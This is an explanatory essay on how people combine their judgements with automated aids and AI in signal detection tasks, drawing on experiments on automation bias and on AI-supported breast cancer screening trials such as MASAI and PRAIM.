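Wickens and Colcombe tested the trade-off between misses and false alarms with student pilots who steered with a joystick while watching a display of nearby aircraft for possible conflicts. An alert that was right about 75% of the time helped them. In the first experiment, for every 80 aircraft, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. In the second, it missed 4 and gave 16. With more false alarms, the pilots complied with the alert less, but they detected conflicts more accurately and steered better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are right to accept extra false alarms in exchange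 for fewer misses.

That conclusion may not hold where real events are rare. More than half of the aircraft in the experiment posed genuine conflicts, so 42 of the 58 alerts in the second version were true. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of aircraft posed conflicts, about 98% of the alerts would be false, and pilots might stop responding to them. This cry-wolf effect isn't universal. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) found no evidence that false alarms from a 95% reliable aid harmed people's performance more than its misses did in a simulated baggage screening task.

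### When the person decides after seeing the verdict

In many workplaces the person examines every case, sees the machine's verdict and makes the final decision. The inspector could ignore the camera, in which case the pair is no better than she is alone, or always accept its verdict, in which case she adds nothing. A better approach is to let the verdict change how much evidence she needs. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe the standard model of this, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. The person uses a lower threshold after the machine flags a case and a higher one after the machine passes it. The pair's hit rate is then

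R_M × (her hit rate after a flag) + q_M × (her hit rate after a pass)

This restates the formula for a supervisor who can overrule the machine, R_M(1 − w) + q_M × r. In signal detection theory, w and r are also linked for a person of given sensitivity. If she rejects castings more readily after the camera passes them, she catches more of its misses but also scraps more sound castings.

Her best thresholds follow from the odds that the casting is cracked. *Calculating Optimal d' for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a recent experiment, gives the rule for errors that cost the same, and it is easy to extend to unequal costs. Suppose an escaped crack costs as much as 100 scrapped sound castings. The inspector should reject a casting when its appearance is at least β times as typical of a cracked casting as of a sound one, where

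β = (probability that it is sound) / (100 × probability that it is cracked)

Of the flagged castings, 495 are sound and 90 are cracked, so β is 495/9,000, or about 1/18. She should reject a flagged casting unless it looks at least 18 times as typical of a sound casting as of a cracked one. Of the passed castings, 9,405 are sound and 10 are cracked, so β is about 9.4, and she should pass the casting unless she sees fairly strong signs of a crack.

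| What the inspector does with the verdict | Cracked castings missed | Sound castings scrapped | Cost per 10,000 castings, in sound castings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 20% | 10% | 2,990 |
| Always accepts it | 10% | 5% | 1,495 |
| Shifts her threshold half as far as she should | 6.6% | 7.1% | 1,360 |
| Shifts her threshold by the ideal amount | 5.7% | 4.7% | 1,030 |

An ideal inspector who finds 80% of cracks when working alone would find only half of the cracks that the camera misses. She is responding correctly to the odds, since only about one in 940 of the castings the camera passes is cracked, but a manager who saw only her lower detection rate might call her complacent. To tell whether its own inspector relies too much on the camera, the foundry must compare her with this ideal, and count the sound castings she scraps as well as the cracks she misses.

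### How well people use a good aid

Bartlett and McCarley tested how close people come to the ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether pictures made of random blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange, sometimes with help from an aid. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every picture whether their answer was correct.

People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% of the time with the aid. They would have been right 93% of the time if they had accepted all of its verdicts. If their errors were independent of the aid's, the aid was right in about 72% of disagreements, but people made the right final decision in only about 57% of them.

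Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven ways of combining two judgements. The table below gives the average difference between the sensitivity each method predicts and the sensitivity people achieved.

| Method | Predicted minus observed sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Add both partners' evidence, with the best weights | +1.00 |
| Add both partners' evidence, with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Shift the threshold by the ideal amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
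| Answer "orange" if either partner does | +0.46 |
| Let the more sensitive partner decide every case | +0.29 |
| Accept the aid's verdict with a probability of 93% | +0.11 |
| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.27 |

People did better than a coin toss would have, but clearly worse than the five best methods. Their results were closest to those of the two least efficient methods. If the foundry tossed a coin, it would miss 15% of cracked castings and scrap 7.5% of sound ones, both worse than with the camera alone.

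People's thresholds moved in the right direction after each of the aid's verdicts, but only about half as far as they should have. A model in which people deferred at random fitted the data about equally well, but only by assuming that some people almost always deferred and others almost never did. Bartlett and McCarley consider the small threshold shift more plausible. A further experiment could separate the two explanations by testing whether people overrule the aid mainly when they are confident, as they would if they shifted their thresholds, or equally often regardless of confidence, as they would if they deferred at random.

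In two of the three experiments, people also saw a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was. They could have accepted the aid's answer when the number was high and trusted themselves when it was low, but they did no better with the number than without it. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference. In further experiments, Bartlett presented the aid's evidence as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or words, and people still used it very inefficiently.

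The same pattern appears in more realistic tasks. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports that people who searched X-ray images of bags for knives with a 93% reliable aid performed closest to the coin toss. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024) reanalysed five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. People using a face recognition system consistently did worse than the system alone. The problem seems to come partly from working with a machine, since McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did.

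### The better the aid, the more people waste

People may lose little by underusing a poor aid. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2020) gave people an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the two better aids improved performance. But people came close to the best result possible with the 60% aid, and fell furthest short of what was possible with the better aids.

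The reason follows from the formula for independent evidence. Suppose each aid is equally accurate on both kinds of case and works with a person whose sensitivity is 2.12, the same as the foundry inspector's.

| Aid's reliability | Aid's sensitivity | Best sensitivity of the pair | Most the person can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 2.18 | 0.06 |
| 85% | 2.07 | 2.97 | 0.84 |
| 96% | 3.50 | 4.10 | 1.97 |

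A person who ignores the aid loses almost none of the pair's possible sensitivity with the 60% aid, but nearly half with the 96% aid.

*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested this prediction with 127 people, varying the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions where people most need the aid. The paper's explanation is that people don't increase their reliance on the aid enough as it gets better or the task gets harder.

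These experiments mostly used simple tasks with little at stake, and the participants in the 2017 experiments were recruited from a university and had used the aid for less than an hour. Professionals who have worked with a machine for years may have learned when to trust it. But that experience would help only if they found out whether they or the machine had been right, as the 2017 participants did after every picture.

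### Too little trust and too much

These results seem to contradict the experiments in the previous section, in which people missed faults that a machine had not reported. Both could occur if people adjust too little to how good a machine is, so that they overuse poor machines and underuse good ones. A person who sides with the machine in half of all disagreements relies too much on one that is barely better than chance and too little on one that is right 96% of the time. Meyer and Kuchar also report that people tend to give too much weight to aids that carry no information and too little to aids that do. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

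The task also affects how much people rely on the aid. In the dot experiments, people had nothing else to do and had to look at each picture before answering. They formed their own opinion and then gave it too much weight. Skitka's students were flying a simulated aircraft and could rely on the aid to alert them when a gauge needed attention. When it gave no alert, many did not look, so they had no opinion to weigh against it. Underuse therefore seems more likely when people examine every case anyway, and over-reliance when checking takes effort and competes with other work. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments differed in many other ways.

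Both errors also occur in skilled work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), an overview of how people work with AI, cites an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. It also cites research in which people gave too little weight to correct AI advice. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would reduce one of these errors and probably increase the other.

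### Comparing the pair with the better partner

In the dot experiments, the aid made people better, but the pair was still worse than the aid alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern across many tasks. The review combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

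People working with AI did better on average than people working alone (g = +0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The comparison with the better partner matters more to an organisation that is free to use either one alone, while the comparison with people alone matters more where the law or safety requires a person to decide.

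The average combines two very different results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two of the three tasks in a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for each task.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair | Disagreements settled correctly | If the better partner always decided |
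|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 60% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 86% | 61% |

The last two columns are calculated from the first three, assuming independent errors, and count only the cases where exactly one partner was right. With the birds, people could tell when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. With the reviews, where they were barely better than chance, they would have done better to accept the AI's verdict every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. In more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, the person made the final decision, so their ability to judge the AI had a large effect on the result.

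The type of task mattered too. The average effect was negative (−0.27) when pairs had to choose between fixed options. It was positive (+0.19) when they created something, such as a text or an image, but that average came from only 34 results and was not statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The review included only experiments that tested both partners separately, so it provides little evidence about tasks that neither can do alone. Comparing the pair with the better partner is also slightly unfair to the pair if the better partner is whichever scored higher in the same experiment, because luck may have raised that partner's score.

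### What newer studies add

Most of the AI systems in that review were older and did not generate text or images. In 2026 the same three researchers published a much larger analysis of generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the latter difference to −0.20.

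The second comparison uses only 54 of the 451 experiments. The others did not measure the AI alone, so they can't show whether the person improved the AI's work or made it worse. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The similarity to the 2024 result makes a large mistake less likely.

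Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were associated with a larger gain over people alone, which was not the case in 2024. Both findings are exploratory because the experiments differed in many ways and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. Earlier work cited in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* found that explanations did not reliably help when the person and the AI were about equally accurate.

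Another approach is to make the AI's confidence more informative. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), people worked with AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured as the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is useless and 100% is perfect. Each increase of 10 percentage points in this measure raised the pair's accuracy, relative to the better partner, by about 2 points. These people evidently benefited from the AI's confidence, unlike people in the dot experiments, who gained nothing from the strength numbers. The foundry would have to test whether its own inspector can use such information.

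The foundry could also use the strength of the camera's evidence without asking the inspector to weigh it. Suppose the camera scraps castings with very strong evidence of a crack, passes those with very little, and sends the rest to the inspector without a verdict. With suitable thresholds, it would pass 84.1% of sound castings and 2.7% of cracked ones, and scrap 0.6% of sound castings and 66.5% of cracked ones. She would examine the remaining castings, about 1,540 out of every 10,000. If she judged them as well as she judges castings in general, the foundry would miss 8.9% of cracked castings and scrap 2.1% of sound ones, both lower rates than with the camera alone.

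However, castings that the camera finds unclear may also be hard for her. If she missed more than about 24% of the cracked castings in this group, instead of her usual 20%, the foundry would miss more cracks than if it had left every decision to the camera.

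## What happens in breast screening, where the arrangements have been tested

Breast screening programmes have counted real outcomes for several ways of combining people and machines, unlike the foundry example, whose numbers are invented. Women without symptoms have breast X-rays, called mammograms, and radiologists read them to decide which women to recall for further tests. About 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. A miss is a cancer that the readers pass as normal, and a false alarm is the recall of a woman without cancer.

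In medical papers, sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or a programme finds. This is the same as reliability on cancer cases, but different from the sensitivity d of signal detection theory.

### Five ways to combine readers

European programmes normally have two people read every mammogram. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German version in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. If either reader finds a mammogram suspicious, a consensus conference with a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman.

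```
              +---[ reader 1 ]---+
mammogram ----+                  +---[ conference ]--- recall
              +---[ reader 2 ]---+
```

For missed cancers, the two readers are in parallel and the conference is in series with both. A cancer that one reader spots is still missed if the conference dismisses it.

Older software put marks on suspicious spots, and a single reader then made the decision.

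```
              +---[ reader's search ]---+
mammogram ----+                         +---[ reader's judgement ]--- recall
              +---[ computer marks  ]---+
```

The marks and the reader's own search are in parallel for noticing the spot. Her judgement is in series with both, because a correct mark does not help if she decides the spot is harmless.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which used AI to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read each mammogram, and a second read only those with the highest AI score.

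```
              +---------------[ reader 1 ]---------------+
mammogram ----+                                          +--- recall
              +---[ high AI score ]-----[ reader 2 ]-----+
```

The AI's score and reader 2 are in series, and together they are in parallel with reader 1. A wrongly low score removes reader 2. It may also reassure reader 1, who can see the score, and the diagram leaves out that risk.

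An AI can also replace one of the two readers.

```
              +---[ reader ]---+
mammogram ----+                +---[ conference ]--- recall
              +---[   AI   ]---+
```

The AI and the reader are then in parallel, but the AI can add nothing unless the people at the conference agree with it.

The German PRAIM study used AI as a safety net. The radiologist read the mammogram first, and an alert appeared only if she called it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious.

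```
              +-----------[ reader's first look ]-----------+
mammogram ----+                                             +--- recall
              +---[ AI alert ]---[ reader's second look ]---+
```

The alert and the second look are in series, and together they are in parallel with the first look. The two looks probably don't fail independently, because the same person may dismiss the same spot twice. In practice, a second radiologist also read each mammogram, and the conference followed.

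### Cancers that the computer did not mark

The US Food and Drug Administration approved R2 ImageChecker, an early marking program, in 1998. It had a high detection rate but placed about two marks on each case, most of them on harmless spots. In a British trial by Taylor and colleagues, 50 readers judged the same 180 cases with and without the marks. On average, the marks made no significant difference to the readers' misses or false alarms.

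Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, studied how readers decide when the program is wrong. The trial had too few such cases, so they assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, most of which the program had missed. Twenty readers judged the cases with the program's marks, and 19 other readers judged them without. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

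| Computer marks on the cancer | Number of cancers | Readers who saw the marks | Readers who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| None | 9 | 21% | 46% |

These figures separate two causes of joint failure. Readers without the marks missed 10% of the cancers that the program had marked correctly and 43% of those it had missed, so the cancers the program missed were also harder for readers. Readers with the marks missed 61% of the cancers the program had missed. The difficulty of the cancers can't explain the extra 18 points, because both groups of readers judged the same ones.

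But some of the difference may come from the readers, because Alberdi and colleagues could not assign them at random. The readers who saw the marks also did worse on the correctly marked cancers, by 9 points, although this gap was not statistically significant. If they were 9 points worse on every kind of cancer, the effect of wrongly placed marks would shrink to 4 points, but the effect of absent marks would still be 16 points.

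Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding those six, readers who had the marks recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers who did not have them.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched less carefully when they saw no marks, or may have noticed something doubtful and taken the absence of a mark as a sign that it was harmless. Relying on a missing mark in this way is partly reasonable when the program marks most cancers, and even an ideal inspector would find fewer of a good camera's misses after seeing its result. But it misleads readers when the program misses far more cancers than they expect. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four believed the program had missed the usual proportion.

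### Help for some readers and harm for others

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the British trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013) to see whether its average result hid opposite effects. They scored each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled. They called a cancer difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the marks.

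The marks increased the 44 weaker readers' recall rate for easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8) and reduced the six best readers' rate for difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). If a program helps weak readers slightly and hinders strong ones, its average effect could be positive, negative or near zero, depending on who took part.

The harm to the best readers is the less certain finding. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and the result rests on six readers and 15 cancers. They picked out the best readers by their unaided results, so some of the six probably had a lucky session and would have done worse in the other session anyway. But luck alone doesn't easily explain the whole drop, because the six found about 40% of difficult cancers without help and about 26% with it, which is slightly below the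 29% that the other readers found without help.

The data also show how far people and the program missed the same cancers. The program correctly marked 37 of the 45 easy cancers but 4 of the 15 difficult ones. If readers and the program failed independently within each group, the coincident-failure ratio for the whole set would be about 1.8. The ratio is approximate, because the paper gives 45 correct marks in one table and 41 in another, and it applies to a test set that included many cancers missed in earlier screening.

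### Readers shown wrong AI ratings

Newer software often rates the whole mammogram. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
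|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. The table compares different mammograms, so harder cases could explain some of the fall, but we can't say how much without unaided readings. Some of the suggestions were too high, so a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against generalising from this simulated system to practice.

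In a pilot study from July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers judge 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that on the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median share that readers recalled fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Their miss rate on these cancers thus roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%.

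With the AI, readers also wrongly recalled fewer of the normal cases on which it had raised a false alarm (61% instead of 79%). Every reader did the unaided session first, so the drop in recalls for both these cases and the missed cancers may mean that readers had become less willing to recall cases by the second session. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the missed cancers slightly less with the AI (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47). This drop was small compared with the fall in detection, so many readers probably looked at the right area and dismissed what they saw.

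All of these experiments used test sets with many machine errors. They measure what a reader does when the machine is wrong, not how often the machine is wrong in a clinic or whether its correct answers make up for its errors.

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial compared complete reading procedures by randomly assigning 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth at each score. Only mammograms that scored 10 had a second reader. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were supposed to reveal the marks only after finishing their own search.

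*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

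| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, with only 7 more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole, because the women were randomly assigned to the groups.

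The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anywhere from about a third fewer interval cancers to nearly a fifth more, although Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial met its goal of showing that the AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%.

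Screening found more cancers in the AI-supported group, although removing a parallel reader should lose some. The AI must have added more than was lost by removing the second reader from mammograms with low scores, but the trial can't show how. Radiologists in the AI-supported group saw the AI's scores and marks, and were also told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. For those roughly 530 women, the AI was almost a separate reader. Separating these effects would take more groups, such as one with a single reader and no AI.

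### The German safety net

PRAIM was much larger, covering 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, but it was not randomised. The 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and Eisemann and colleagues put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used it.

Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers therefore adjusted the results for who read each mammogram and whether the AI had tagged it as normal.

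| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Screening found more cancers in the AI group both before and after adjustment, and the adjusted increase was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). But the finding that AI did not increase recalls holds only after adjustment, so it is less secure than the equivalent finding in MASAI.

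Readers saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. The reader who saw the alert had missed them, but the other reader might have caught some. The total is still plausible, since 204 cancers are about 0.8 per 1,000 women and the adjusted gain was 1.0 per 1,000.

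Readers rejected the other 1,156 alerts. If any of those women had cancer, a reader missed it by overruling a correct alert, which is the kind of failure that can happen in the series part of the diagram. Eisemann and colleagues planned to check the rejected alerts after two to three years of follow-up.

The "normal" tags allow a rough test of whether reassurance makes readers less careful. The AI tagged mammograms in both groups, but only radiologists using the AI viewer could see the tags. Among women with tagged mammograms, readers found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). Complacency would lower the rate in the AI group, but chance or the radiologists' choice of viewer could also explain the difference. Readers in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with tagged mammograms, which we would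 not expect if they had stopped looking.

Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged mammogram and 67 seconds on each of the others. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would happen if nobody read the tagged mammograms, which were 57% of the total. The AI would then be in series with the readers, since a wrong tag alone would cause a cancer to be missed. In the AI group, screening would have missed the 20 cancers, out of 1,679. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls.

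### AI in place of the second reader

In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and an AI all read the same mammograms, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%), with 4% fewer recalls. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* adds that the radiologists did not see the AI's results before their own reading.

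*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised the number of cancers found by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. The researchers had to assume what a conference would have decided about women whom only the AI flagged. They later ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and had to reset its threshold because the new mammograms differed from the earlier ones.

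### Cancers that everyone misses

The cancers that both the person and the machine missed are the hardest to count, because radiologists recall only women whom one or the other has flagged. If neither flags a woman who has cancer, it is found later, when she has symptoms or at another screening, or it is never found.

Interval cancers are therefore an imperfect count, because they include cancers that no reader could have caught. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). The other cancers may have grown after the screening or been invisible on a mammogram.

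They also leave out cancers that have not yet been detected. The two MASAI groups should have contained about the same number of cancers, but the known totals are 420 with AI and 355 without. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Much of the gap is probably due to cancers in the control group that had not caused symptoms by the end of the follow-up. If the control group also had 420 cancers, double reading found 62% of them, not 73.8%.

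Not all of those misses would be harmful. Of the 76 extra cancers found with AI, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do. In PRAIM, in situ cancers made up more than half of the adjusted gain. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm counts as a success in these tables, although the woman may have treatment she did not need.

Estimating the joint misses from the cancers that somebody did find works only if the misses are independent, which is what we want to test. In the original foundry example, where they are independent, multiplying the 180 castings that only the camera catches by the 80 that only the inspector catches, and dividing by the 720 that both catch, correctly gives the 20 that both miss. With easy and hard cracks, the three counts are 150, 50 and 750, and the same calculation gives 10 when the true number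 is 50.

MASAI can't test independence either. The AI did not score the control group's mammograms, and the readers in the other group could see its scores, so neither group has separate verdicts from the AI and an unaided reader.

Better evidence comes from running an AI on old mammograms after the interval cancers are known. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a study of Norwegian data, reports that the newer version of an AI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that readers had found at screening, but only 44.5% of interval cancers. Under a sorting rule like MASAI's, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. The previous version's figures were 87.1% and 45.0%, so the newer version improved only on the cancers that readers already find.

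In the British study, with 39 months of follow-up, the first reader found 43.7% of cancers and the AI found 54.1%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 26% of cancers (0.563 × 0.459), and a pair in parallel would flag the other 74%. Without that assumption, the pair could flag from 54% to 98%.

The AI in that study missed 75% of the interval cancers, which had got past the human readers, compared with 46% of all cancers, a ratio of about 1.6. Some of the excess comes from cancers that were not yet visible, which no combination of readers would have caught. For the other cancers, the 74% is probably too high.
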